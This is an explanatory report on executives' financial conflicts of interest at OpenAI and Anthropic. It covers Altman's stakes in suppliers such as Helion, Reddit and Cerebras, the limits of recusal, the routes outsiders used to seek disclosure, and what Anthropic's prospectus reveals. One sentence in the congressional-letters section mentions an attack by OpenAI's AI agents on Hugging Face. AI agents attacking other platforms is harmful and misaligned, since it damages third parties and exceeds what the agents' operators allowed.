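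Helion then cited the contract in talks with investors. It had cut its target to $250 million at a valuation of $15 billion, but in June it raised $465 million at $15.5 billion, according to Tech Times' *Helion Raises $465 Million at $15.5 Billion* (2026). By the same calculation as before, Altman's stake would now be worth about $4.9 billion before dilution. Wallstreetcn values the stake at no less than $4.1 billion, which would be about 26 per cent of the company, so either dilution has reduced his share or the estimate is cautious.

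The board's safeguards therefore stopped a $500 million investment but not a contract that helped Helion raise money. Nobody can say how much the contract contributed to the rise in Helion's valuation from $5.4 billion to $15.5 billion. In Altman's favour, other large companies have also backed Helion. Microsoft has agreed to buy its power from 2028, and Thrive Capital invested in the June round. But these endorsements carry less weight because Microsoft and Thrive, like SoftBank, are large investors in OpenAI and have their own reasons to stay on good terms with Altman.

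### Reddit and Cerebras

In May 2024 OpenAI signed a $200 million deal for Reddit's data. The news raised Reddit's share price by more than 10 per cent, which added $69 million to the value of Altman's stake. OpenAI said at the time that its chief operating officer had led the deal and its independent directors had approved it.

Altman gave a fuller account in court two years later. He said the deal had come out of mediation, under threat of legal action, and that the board had asked him to take part because he knew the most about it. Molo said Altman had an "obvious conflict" in leading the negotiations. Altman answered that other people were in the room with him, that the board would approve any final terms, and that this was a "well-discussed standard corporate recusal".

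Both accounts can be true, since the chief operating officer could have led talks that Altman joined. But anyone who read the 2024 announcement would have assumed that Altman had stayed out of them. By his own description, he worked on the deal instead of recusing himself from the negotiation, and people without a stake in Reddit approved the result.

This arrangement can be sensible if the reviewers know enough to reject what the expert brings them. The directors had asked Altman to take part because he had more context than anyone else, so they may have struggled to tell whether someone without Reddit shares would have got a lower price.

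Cerebras is a different case because the contract is huge and Altman's stake is small. In January 2026, OpenAI agreed to use 750 megawatts of Cerebras's computing systems in a deal worth more than $10 billion. By the time Cerebras filed to go public in April, the agreement had grown to $20 billion, according to Axios' *Inside Cerebras' IPO filing* (2026). That is nearly 40 times Cerebras's 2025 revenue of about $510 million. OpenAI also agreed to lend Cerebras $1 billion and can earn a stake of about 10 per cent in the company.

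Altman's $3.2 million stake in Cerebras was about 0.1 per cent of the known total. Wallstreetcn reports that it grew more than sixfold in the next six months, to perhaps $20 million. Even that seems unlikely to have swayed him, given that he has over a billion dollars in Helion. OpenAI's own potential stake in Cerebras gives him a much more ordinary reason to want the company to do well. The trial coverage has less detail about who proposed and approved this deal than about the Helion and Reddit deals. That gap matters more here than the size of Altman's stake, because another OpenAI executive also invested in Cerebras.

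Altman can move Cerebras's share price with a public statement, even without a new deal. In October 2026, Cerebras shares fell nearly 20 per cent in a week after a report raised doubts about how much OpenAI would use the company's chips. Altman then wrote on X that Cerebras was a "close partner", and the shares rose nearly 7 per cent in overnight trading, according to Asianet Newsable's *Cerebras Stock Gets A Boost*. It is unclear whether he still owned any shares. A chief executive has good reasons to correct rumours about a supplier, but this is another kind of influence that recusal from a vote does not limit.

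### What recusal leaves out

When Molo asked what recusal had meant in practice, Altman said it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms". Before a deal reaches that point, somebody has to think of the supplier, persuade colleagues that it's worth their time, decide who will study it, and choose which alternatives to compare it with.

Suppose OpenAI could sign with one of three energy companies, in deals worth $100 million, $80 million or $50 million to OpenAI. The chief executive owns a third of the company offering the $50 million deal, and he brings only that deal to the board. He leaves the room before the vote. The directors are honest and approve the deal because $50 million is better than nothing. OpenAI is $50 million worse off than it could have been, even though nobody with a conflict of interest voted.

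Altman recused himself from the Helion decisions, but he made the introduction in 2022 and proposed the investment in 2026, which weakens the recusal. He also acknowledged that he spends "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI securing energy and computing power, and until March he did so while chairing an energy company.

Even when Altman recuses himself, employees still know that he has invested in the company they are assessing. The staff who doubted Helion's technology worked for one of its largest investors, or for people who reported to him. In this case they seem to have given their honest opinion, and OpenAI said no. But the ones who avoided the Slack channel left no written objections that a director or regulator could read later. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a decision register that confidentially records who objected and why, which might have given these employees a safer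 place to write their objections.

OpenAI could use Altman's knowledge of startups without letting him choose the candidate for a deal. His defenders can reasonably argue that he knows hundreds of startups from the inside, and that OpenAI could miss some of its best opportunities if he could never mention a company he has invested in. Helion's spokesperson called him a longtime champion of the company, and his early support may turn out to have been good judgement. He could tell an executive with no stake in Helion about the company, and that executive could compare it with its competitors before anyone asked the board for money.

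The talks with the rocket maker Stoke Space show how far a proposal can get before there is a vote from which Altman could recuse himself. In the summer of 2025, Altman asked Stoke to work with OpenAI on data centres in space and suggested that OpenAI buy the company or take a controlling stake. His husband had invested in Stoke through Hydrazine, now the couple's family office (a private firm that manages a family's money). That December, sources close to OpenAI told the Journal that negotiations had stopped, but discussions about a rocket-launch agreement continued in 2026. In February, Altman publicly called the idea of data centres in space "ridiculous", surprising some people close to the negotiations.

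Money may not have been the main reason for Altman's interest in Stoke, which hopes to compete with Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. OpenAI has also invested in Merge Labs, a startup that Altman helped to found. Merge works on brain-computer interfaces, which let brains and computers exchange signals, and competes with Musk's Neuralink. Altman sits on Merge's board but owns no shares in it, so a register of his shareholdings would not include it. He would still have reasons to want OpenAI to support the company, both as a founder and as Musk's rival.

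### The case for and against owning no OpenAI shares

Altman holds no direct equity in OpenAI, and his salary was $66,000 in 2024. He has given several reasons for this. He told a Senate hearing in 2023 that he did the job because he loved it. Mascarenhas reports in *Sam Altman's Tangle of Investments* that he said he didn't need the money. The Journal reported in 2024 that he didn't want the lure of wealth to corrupt the safe development of AI.

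Altman has less financial reason to release models quickly than Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Brockman has a stake worth nearly $30 billion, or about 3.5 per cent of the company at its $852 billion valuation. If a launch raised OpenAI's value by 5 per cent, he would gain about $1.5 billion. Altman would gain nothing directly, so a delay would cost him much less. Altman still has a reputation to protect, and some of his other companies would benefit from a bigger OpenAI, but he has less reason than most technology executives to exaggerate his own company's value.

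Deals with suppliers have the opposite effect. If OpenAI pays too much, Altman loses nothing as a shareholder, and he gains if he owns part of the supplier. Public companies usually address this by paying top executives partly in shares and barring them from holding significant outside stakes. The Helion proposal suggests that the ban matters more than the pay in shares.

If Helion was really worth the $15.5 billion at which it raised money in June, OpenAI's $500 million investment at a $35 billion valuation would have bought shares worth about $221 million, a loss of $279 million. If Altman had owned as much of OpenAI as Brockman does, his share of that loss would have been about $10 million. The $35 billion valuation would also have added roughly $6 billion to his Helion stake on paper. He would have needed an enormous stake in OpenAI for his share of the loss to be significant compared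 with that gain.

In September 2026 Altman told Vanity Fair that turning down OpenAI shares had been a mistake and had become a "big trust-destroying thing", according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price* (Dina, 2026). He may be right that investors would trust him more if he owned some. But taking OpenAI shares now would barely change his interest in Helion, and it would give him a large personal stake in every launch. Selling his Helion shares would address the conflict directly, though a third of a private company with no revenue yet is probably hard to sell, and a rushed sale might damage the company.

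Altman has a small indirect interest in OpenAI through an old Y Combinator investment. He acknowledged this at the trial, and critics compared it with his 2023 statement to the Senate: "I have no equity in OpenAI." That statement was at best incomplete. But if the interest is the "tiny, tiny sliver" he described to Vanity Fair, it is much less informative about his incentives than his investment in Helion.

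In the same interview, he said he used to be very motivated by money but there was nothing more he wanted to buy. Asked whether he did the job for power, he said this "would be closer to true", and that he wanted the most interesting and impactful job in the world. People aren't always good judges of their own motives, but if he is right about his, his most important motive would remain even if he sold all his shares.

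### Greg Brockman

Brockman's fortune also surprised the public. At the trial, he disclosed a stake of nearly $30 billion and said he had not personally invested any money in OpenAI, according to Newsday (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) describes him as one of the company's largest individual shareholders. Musk's lawyers emphasized a 2017 journal entry in which Brockman asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" The entry shows that he thought about money while OpenAI was still a non-profit, but it can't show whether money determined any of his later actions.

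According to the trial report *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake*, Altman gave Brockman an interest in the Altman family office that was worth $10 million in 2017, and emails in the case describe it as Brockman's initial pay at OpenAI. Musk, then OpenAI's main funder, did not hear about it straight away. Brockman testified that he and Altman told Musk in 2017, when Musk asked.

Musk's lawyers argued that Brockman's interest in Altman's family office gave him a financial reason to side with Altman, who was behind OpenAI's change to a for-profit structure, The American Bazaar reports. This isn't a very convincing explanation of Brockman's loyalty. He stood to make thousands of times more from his OpenAI shares than the family office interest was worth in 2017, and those shares alone gave him a strong reason to support the change.

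When Altman recuses himself from a decision about one of his companies, the person who takes over should have no stake in that company. Brockman, his second-in-command and an obvious choice to stand in, has invested in Helion, where Altman is also a shareholder, as well as in Cerebras and CoreWeave, a cloud computing company that also has a major partnership with OpenAI. Brockman also testified that he holds a percentage of Altman's family fund, so he might benefit from Altman's other investments too.

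## How outside bodies have sought disclosure from OpenAI

Most of the figures for Altman's and Brockman's holdings became public because Elon Musk sued OpenAI, which let his lawyers demand documents and question executives under oath. Others have looked into conflicts of interest at OpenAI through means with less legal force. Two watchdog groups compiled public records, a complaint was filed with the US tax authority, and a congressional committee and ten state attorneys general (the states' chief legal officers) wrote letters. These efforts have revealed little that newspapers had not already reported.

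| Route | Power to compel answers | What it brought out | Timing | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The OpenAI Files | None | Over 200 sources, much of the material already public | Published June 2025 | No reply from OpenAI to press questions |
| Tax complaint | The tax authority can demand records, but the complainant can't | Nothing public | No deadline | No public finding |
| Musk's lawsuit | Court orders and testimony under oath | Altman's stakes in nine companies, Brockman's shares, internal papers | Almost two years from filing to verdict | Claims dismissed as too late |
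| House Oversight Committee's letter | A subpoena is possible, but the letter was only a request | Nothing public | Two-week deadline, May 2026 | No public answer |
| Ten attorneys general's letter | None of their own, though the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can question a company that wants to list | Nothing public | Sent May 2026 | SEC declined to comment, and OpenAI postponed its listing |

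### Why it matters that OpenAI began as a charity

An ordinary private company has to disclose its executives' investments to its board and perhaps its shareholders, but to hardly anyone else. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and its parent is still a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code. Such a charity pays little or no tax, and in return it has to use its assets for its stated purpose. Under the ban on private inurement, its insiders may take fair pay but no share of its earnings. A wider rule on private benefit forbids running a charity largely for the benefit of private people, insiders or not.

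If a charity pays one of its directors $5 million for a building worth $3 million, the excess benefit is $2 million. The director must return that amount with interest and pay a 25 per cent tax on it, or $500,000. If he had sold the building for $3 million, he would owe nothing, despite having the same conflict of interest. To apply the rule, an investigator therefore needs to know what the asset was worth and how the charity set the price.

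It's less clear how well the rule covers a case like Altman's proposal that OpenAI invest in Helion, because the money would have come from OpenAI's for-profit arm and Altman would have gained only indirectly.

Anyone can file a free complaint with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) that a charity is breaking these rules, and the IRS can choose to examine the charity's books. But tax confidentiality law stops it from telling the complainant whether it has opened an examination or what it found. Unless the IRS revoked OpenAI's exemption, which would be public, outsiders couldn't tell whether it had investigated a complaint. In October 2025, experts and advocates quoted by LAist said that OpenAI's new structure could revive worries about its use of charitable tax exemptions.

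### What Delaware and California obtained

A charity's beneficiaries can rarely supervise it themselves, so state law gives the job to the attorney general. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the attorney general represents OpenAI's beneficiaries, "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charities that operate or hold assets in the state, even if incorporated elsewhere.

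The attorneys general of Delaware and California had leverage over OpenAI because it wanted them to agree not to oppose its restructuring. OpenAI originally planned to end its nonprofit's oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on 9 October 2024, hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis, and worked with her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta. In May 2025 OpenAI dropped that plan and proposed a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, which the nonprofit would control. Both attorneys general accepted the new plan in late October 2025.

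They attached conditions. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has the sole right to appoint the company's directors and can remove them. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Aguilar and Bracy, 2026) points out that the nonprofit holds this power through a special class of share, so it could sell its entire stake of roughly 26 per cent and still control the board. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A committee of the nonprofit can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but can't be one of its directors. The committee's power to halt a release is the sort of identifiable power that Rosenbacke and colleagues want labs to publish, though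 they would also want evidence that someone had tested it.

The conditions on conflicts of interest are weaker. In the memorandum it signed with the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI promises "robust" conflict policies, a board with a majority of independent directors, and an audit and risk committee made up entirely of independent directors. But the board decides who counts as independent, and OpenAI doesn't have to publish the policies. Only two of the nonprofit's directors, including Kolter, have to stay off the company's board, so most of the people supervising the company can also direct it. Those who serve on both boards must take annual training on where their duties lie.

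OpenAI must give Bonta 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, alters the company's mission, weakens the nonprofit's special shares or moves its headquarters out of California. This requirement does not cover deals with businesses that the chief executive partly owns, so OpenAI could have made the Helion investment without telling Bonta beforehand. His office can ask about such deals when it meets senior company staff each quarter or the nonprofit's directors twice a year, but it does not have to publish the answers.

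Bonta also agreed not to object while "solely relying" on what OpenAI had told him. This gives him some leverage, because the agreement depends on OpenAI having left out no material fact. But someone would first have to discover any omission, and the memorandum doesn't say how.

Critics doubt that the nonprofit's control means much in practice. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called it "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. In its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, his group had already urged both attorneys general to reject an earlier version of the plan. Aguilar and Bracy object that no independent appraiser confirmed that the Foundation received fair value for what it gave up. Jennings had Moelis analyse the transaction, but her announcement contains no valuation that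 an outsider could check.

Bonta's office has since confirmed an ongoing investigation into OpenAI, in reply to a public records request from EyesOnOpenAI, the coalition of more than 50 organisations to which Aguilar and Bracy belong. Aguilar and Bracy don't say what the investigation covers, so it may have nothing to do with executives' investments.

### The OpenAI Files

Two nonprofit watchdogs, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published the OpenAI Files on 18 June 2025, while the attorneys general were still reviewing the restructuring. They had no power to demand information, so they collected legal complaints, press reports, open letters, social media posts and the accounts of dozens of former employees, and arranged them by subject. Nolan (2025) wrote in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* that much of the material had already appeared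 in the press.

The watchdogs described agreements that discouraged departing staff from criticising the company, threats to equity that staff had already earned, and broken safety commitments. The Tech Oversight Project's *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025) summarises their finding that some of the directors overseeing the restructuring had significant potential conflicts of interest. An investor in a company that sells to OpenAI, for example, might gain from a structure that helps OpenAI raise more money.

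A compilation like this takes few resources to produce, and readers can trace each claim to its source. It also brings together facts that had appeared years apart, such as a director's investment and the decision it bears on. But a large number of sources can give a false impression of certainty. If three newspapers quote the same former employee, a reader may count one piece of evidence as three. The watchdogs could write about Altman's stake in Helion, but they couldn't have produced the $1.7 billion figure that came out in court eleven months later.

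The Files had little visible effect on OpenAI, which did not respond to Nolan's request for comment. The watchdogs wanted the nonprofit's mission to keep coming first, and the October conditions partly address that. But OpenAI had abandoned its plan to remove the nonprofit's oversight a month before the Files came out, and Jennings attributes that change to pressure from her office and Bonta's.

### What came out of Musk's lawsuit

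Few private citizens can sue over how a charity is run. Musk based his case on the $38 million he had given OpenAI when it was a nonprofit. He accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves, and alleged that Altman had steered OpenAI towards companies he partly owned. That allegation made Altman's investments relevant to the case, and in a US civil lawsuit each side can demand relevant documents from the other. A judge can punish a refusal.

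The trial lasted three weeks in the spring of 2026. In addition to the list of nine companies and Brockman's shareholding, it produced sworn accounts of how OpenAI had handled particular deals. Altman had to explain how recusal had worked in practice, which no press release had covered. The chairman, Bret Taylor, testified that Altman had been "forthright" and "proactive and transparent" about his other companies, according to *Sam Altman’s Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI’s IPO*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times. Taylor had made similar statements before, but at trial an opposing lawyer could question him about them.

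On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to reject Musk's claims as filed too late, and the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, adopted their advisory verdict. The law allows three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives the cut-off dates as August 2021 for the first count and August 2022 for the second. Musk said he had only understood what OpenAI was becoming in 2023, but the jury didn't accept that this made his claims timely.

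So the court never decided whether OpenAI had broken its charitable promises, or whether Altman's dealings with Helion or Reddit were proper. Both sides have exaggerated the result. Musk said there was "no question" that the two men had enriched themselves by "stealing a charity", and OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, said the verdict confirmed that the suit was an attempt to sabotage a competitor. The jury made neither finding. Musk promised to appeal. His AI company, xAI, was also pursuing an appeal against OpenAI that summer, but in a separate case about trade secrets.

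Altman's stakes remain on the public record even though he won the case, and the House committee and the ten attorneys general both took up his investments during the trial. This makes litigation the most productive of the five routes, but it isn't a reliable system of oversight. A plaintiff must have standing to sue and enough money to keep going for two years. If the parties had settled before trial, much of the evidence would probably have stayed private. The exhibit also shows the value of Altman's holdings on only one day, and he has no duty to update it for the public.

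### Two letters in one week

On 8 May 2026, during the trial, James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Altman (House Oversight Committee, 2026). He said he was investigating whether executives could use a nonprofit's money to inflate the value of companies they had invested in. He asked for a briefing from whoever oversees the audit committee that OpenAI's board had created to review conflicts of interest. He also asked for every document about that committee since 2015 and all of OpenAI's past and present conflict-of-interest policies for directors and officers.

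These requests were sensible because the policies and the audit committee's findings are still secret, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Oversight chair seeks information from OpenAI’s Sam Altman about potential financial conflicts* (2026). Comer did not ask for a list of Altman's investments, but the audit committee's papers would presumably show which ones it had examined and whether it had ever refused a deal.

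Comer gave OpenAI until 22 May to respond. His letter cited the committee's broad authority to investigate, but it was a request that OpenAI could legally ignore unless a subpoena followed. No answer has become public. OpenAI may have replied privately, since the committee does not have to publish what it receives, but investors and the public would have learned nothing from such a reply.

That summer, House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions about the July attack by its AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and asked for answers by 24 August (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*). As the minority party, they could not compel testimony. OpenAI replied a week late. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Greg Casar, who had led the request, complained that the reply was insufficient. OpenAI had referred him to a conference talk,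 a blog post and reports that were already public.

Ten state attorneys general, led by Montana's Austin Knudsen, wrote to the SEC on 12 May, four days after Comer's letter. They asked for especially strict scrutiny of OpenAI's filings before it sold shares to the public, and for more detail about Altman's dismissal in 2023 and any safeguards against his conflicts of interest. In a passage quoted in the West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI*, they accused him of "a history of self-dealing", though no court has made such a finding.

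The attorneys general got involved because of state pensions. Many pension funds hold investments that track a stock market index, and those investments have to include any company that joins the index. Once OpenAI joined, the funds would be "forced buyers" of its shares, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026). If OpenAI overpaid a company that Altman partly owned, retired teachers in Montana would bear a small part of the loss. The attorneys general added that Altman would bear little of that loss, because he holds no direct equity in OpenAI.

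The SEC declined to comment. On 8 June OpenAI announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). SEC staff may have questioned the company about Altman's investments since then, but outsiders can't see the draft or any comments on it. OpenAI later postponed the listing, which is now expected in 2027, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. If the letter has any effect, it may not be visible until then.

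In June 2026 a coalition of 42 state attorneys general opened an investigation into OpenAI, and New York served a subpoena for records on advertising, user data, minors and internal policies, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is under investigation by 42 state attorneys general* (2026). PBS News reports that OpenAI said it would respond "constructively". That investigation is about harm to users. The ten states may have had no equally direct legal claim over Altman's investments, which would explain why they turned to the SEC rather than issuing subpoenas themselves.

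### Whether the scrutiny is a weapon

OpenAI's defenders can say that the people demanding openness have their own incentives. Musk founded xAI in 2023, and it is now part of SpaceX. He asked the court for $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and the reversal of the restructuring, any of which would have badly damaged a competitor. OpenAI argued that he had "unclean hands" because he had tried to hire away its staff to build a rival business. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* notes that the jurors never reached that argument because they had already found that he sued too late.

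Politics may also have played a part. All ten attorneys general are Republicans, and Comer had supported Musk's work to cut government spending for the Trump administration. Raw Story's *GOP zeroes in on Sam Altman for self-dealing* reports the charge that Republicans are pursuing Altman while ignoring the Trump family's investments. Raw Story is a partisan outlet, but the double standard it describes would matter if it were real.

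Neither rivalry nor party explains all of the scrutiny. Altman is an ally of President Trump and has generally supported Republican efforts to pass AI rules that the industry likes. Jennings and Bonta, who imposed the only binding conditions, are Democrats. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of nonprofit, labour and philanthropic groups, also wrote to the SEC, asking for the listing to be paused or made conditional until OpenAI had fully disclosed its governance risks. OpenAI (2025) told Bonta's office that Musk was already litigating some of the arguments made in a petition against the restructuring. This overlap is weak evidence of coordination, because critics may make the same argument as Musk without working for him.

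A better reply to the charge that Musk had bad motives is that documents can be checked no matter who obtains them. Altman's Helion stake was worth $1.7 billion at the end of 2025 whether Musk wanted to protect a charity or ruin a competitor, and OpenAI's lawyers were in court and could challenge the exhibit. Musk's hostility may have helped, because a neutral party would have had less reason to spend two years and a lot of money getting the evidence.

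The reply is less convincing about the story someone builds from the documents. Musk's lawyers chose which lines of Brockman's journal to read out. Comer's letter describes the proposed $500 million investment in Helion but doesn't mention that OpenAI turned it down, perhaps because he didn't know. Readers can correct such slant if they have the rest of the record, which in Brockman's case would mean the rest of his journal.

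It doesn't work at all for the choice of target. Suppose the chief executives of three labs own equally large stakes in their suppliers, and an official investigates only the one who has fallen out with the official's party. Even if every document the official published were accurate, the public would wrongly conclude that this executive's lab was the worst of the three. The other two chief executives would learn that they can protect themselves by staying on good terms with the party, and might see less need to sell their stakes.

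A charity controls OpenAI, and no charity controls its main competitors. This difference is a good reason for Delaware and California to single out OpenAI, and Comer relied on it too. The ten attorneys general argued instead that pension funds would have to buy OpenAI's shares. That argument doesn't justify singling out OpenAI, because SpaceX and Anthropic were also preparing to go public when the attorneys general wrote, and an index fund would have to buy those shares as well. If they had asked the SEC to examine executives' outside interests at all three companies, they would have protected their pensioners better, and OpenAI would have found it harder to dismiss the request as politics.

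## What Anthropic's stock-market prospectus discloses

Musk's lawyers needed a lawsuit to find out what Sam Altman owned, but a company that wants to sell shares to the American public has to publish much of this kind of information itself. Anthropic filed its prospectus with the SEC on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. The prospectus shows how much the founders own, how the company's suppliers finance it, and who can outvote the trust that oversees its mission.

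### What the law requires

SEC rules require four kinds of information that bear on conflicts of interest.

- **Pay.** The company reports what it gives its chief executive, its finance chief and its three other best-paid executive officers, including shares and options.
- **Shareholdings.** It lists the shares of those executives, of every director, and of anyone who owns more than 5 per cent of a class of voting shares. Shares count if the person can vote or sell them, even if someone else would get the money. The company must also say if directors or executives have pledged shares as security for loans.
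- **Independence.** It names the directors who count as independent. Under Nasdaq's rules, a recent job at the company disqualifies a director, but owning its shares does not.
- **Related-party transactions.** It describes any deal above $120,000 in which a director, executive officer, large shareholder or close relative of one has a material interest. A prospectus goes back about three years.

Suppose Priya is a director of a lab that pays her brother's building firm $2 million to fit out an office. The lab has to name her in the prospectus, describe the deal and estimate the value of her brother's interest in it. The lab could leave the deal out if the job cost $100,000. It could also do so if the family's only interest were a 5 per cent stake in the building firm, because the rules generally ignore stakes below 10 per cent in the other company.

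After the listing, directors, executive officers and holders of more than 10 per cent of the company's shares must report any trades or gifts of those shares, usually within two business days. The company updates the other information every year.

Investors can sue over a materially false prospectus, so its claims carry more weight than those in a press release. But the SEC does not vouch for them. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) has the standard warning that it is a criminal offence to say that a regulator has approved the shares or checked the document's accuracy.

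### What the founders and directors own

The table uses the holdings in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, valued at the $83 that buyers paid in the offering.

| Person | Shares after the offering | Value at $83 |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the seven founders | 237 to 241 million | About $20 billion |
| Krishna Rao, finance chief | 9.5 million, nearly all options | Up to $788 million |
| Vas Narasimhan, director | 176,050 | $14.6 million |
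| Reed Hastings, lead independent director | 9,410 | $781,000 |
| Christopher Liddell, director | 9,410 | $781,000 |
| Yasmin Razavi, director | None | None |

Options are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. Rao has to pay that price to use his, so they are worth less than they appear in the table.

The founders' pay matters little compared with stakes of this size. Each founder's holding includes 639,500 restricted stock units, shares the company has promised as pay and will hand over later. At $83 a share, these units are worth $53 million, as much as a founder would gain from a 0.3 per cent rise in the share price.

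If delaying a model lowered the share price by 10 per cent, each founder would lose about $2 billion on paper. Altman largely avoids that conflict because he has no direct stake in OpenAI. But Anthropic's founders have more reason than he does to resist an overpriced supplier, unless they also own part of that supplier.

The founders have pledged to give 80 per cent of their equity to charity, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. If the chief executive, Dario Amodei, keeps that promise, he loses about $400 million of the $2 billion and his chosen causes lose the rest. The pledge weakens the conflict of interest but doesn't end it, because people may be as reluctant to lose money meant for a cause they believe in as to lose their own. Founders who are directors or executive officers have to report gifts of shares, so outsiders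 will be able to check some of the giving.

People who give shares away can sometimes keep the right to vote them. Amodei can vote 4.6 million shares, worth $384 million, that belong to donor-advised funds (charitable accounts whose donors recommend where the money goes). Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found the two irrevocable agreements that give him those votes.

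Razavi's reported holding of zero shares is a misleading guide to her incentives. She is a general partner at Spark Capital, a venture capital firm whose funds hold Anthropic shares, but she disclaims ownership of those shares. Venture partners usually receive part of their funds' profits.

Hastings, who co-founded Netflix, set up a donor-advised fund that expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of shares in the offering, over 380 times the value of his own holding. He would not profit personally, but a director may find it harder to vote for a costly delay if it would shrink a charitable fund he created. The fund's purchase would not have counted towards Hastings's holding in the table, whereas a possible $3 million purchase by Liddell and his wife would have counted towards Liddell's. Anthropic disclosed both plans.

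### Investors that are also suppliers

Anthropic buys computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also own part of the company. They resell its Claude models to their own cloud customers and develop competing models. In the filing, Anthropic calls them "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Sales through the three companies brought in 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2023.

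| Company | Money for Anthropic | What Anthropic must spend |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $13 billion or $18 billion invested so far, with more available | At least $110 billion by 2036 |
| Google | $30 billion that it can tie to revenue targets | At least $114.5 billion by 2033 |
| Microsoft | Part of a $26 billion share purchase by six suppliers | At least $44.9 billion |
| Broadcom | Up to $42 billion of credit for chip rent, and part of the same share purchase | Quarterly rent on chips |

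Hindustan Times reports that Amazon has invested $18 billion in Anthropic and could invest up to $15 billion more, while NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO* puts those figures at $13 billion and $20 billion. Both pairs total $33 billion, so the first report probably includes in the amount already invested a $5 billion payment that the second lists as still to come.

Amazon releases up to $15 billion in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches agreed levels of computing capacity. An Anthropic subsidiary owes Broadcom rent on chips every quarter, and instead of paying cash, Anthropic can issue notes, which are promises to pay later. The notes carry 9 per cent annual interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt each quarter, so a $1 billion rent bill would grow to about $1.09 billion in a year. If Anthropic issued the note during what the contract calls a Breach Period, the rate would be 13 per cent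 and the debt would grow to about $1.14 billion.

These terms give Anthropic reasons to grow quickly that do not depend on anyone's personal shareholding. Postponing a new data centre might delay Amazon's next $5 billion, and holding back a model for three more months of testing might cause Anthropic to miss a revenue target and lose some of Google's money. Lessig's term "dependence corruption" would apply if such pressures began to change how Anthropic judged its models' risks, but the contracts do not show whether this has happened.

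Anthropic can probably afford a short slowdown. At the end of September it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). That is almost twice the $69.8 billion it had to pay over the next twelve months under its purchase and lease commitments. But those commitments total about $895 billion, so a long slowdown would be much harder to afford.

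Amazon has no votes, board seat or observer at Anthropic, and the contracts cap its stake at 12 per cent. These terms limit Amazon's formal power, but the lack of votes may also put its deals outside the related-party rule, because the 5 per cent test for large shareholders counts only voting shares. Many of the details came out under a separate requirement to publish important contracts. Anthropic filed 33 exhibits with its prospectus but blacked out the price of a set of chips, Google's revenue targets and the capacity levels in Amazon's agreement. The rules allow this for confidential information that a company considers immaterial to investors. Outsiders know that a delay could cost Anthropic some of Google's money, but not how long the delay would have to be.

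Partners' own filings can fill some gaps. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's amended prospectus with what its suppliers, investors and hosts had filed that year. It found 18 relationships, of which only four appeared by name on both sides. Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to Akamai, an internet infrastructure company whose filings name Anthropic, but Anthropic's prospectus never names Akamai. This commitment is only a little over 1 per cent of Anthropic's total, so the omission may be innocent, but it is still a large sum to miss by reading only Anthropic's documents.

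### Who can outvote whom

Anthropic has five classes of share, which separate ownership from control.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mostly business partners such as Amazon | Generally none | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, a company owned by the seven founders | 50.1 per cent on general shareholder matters | No |
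| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | No |

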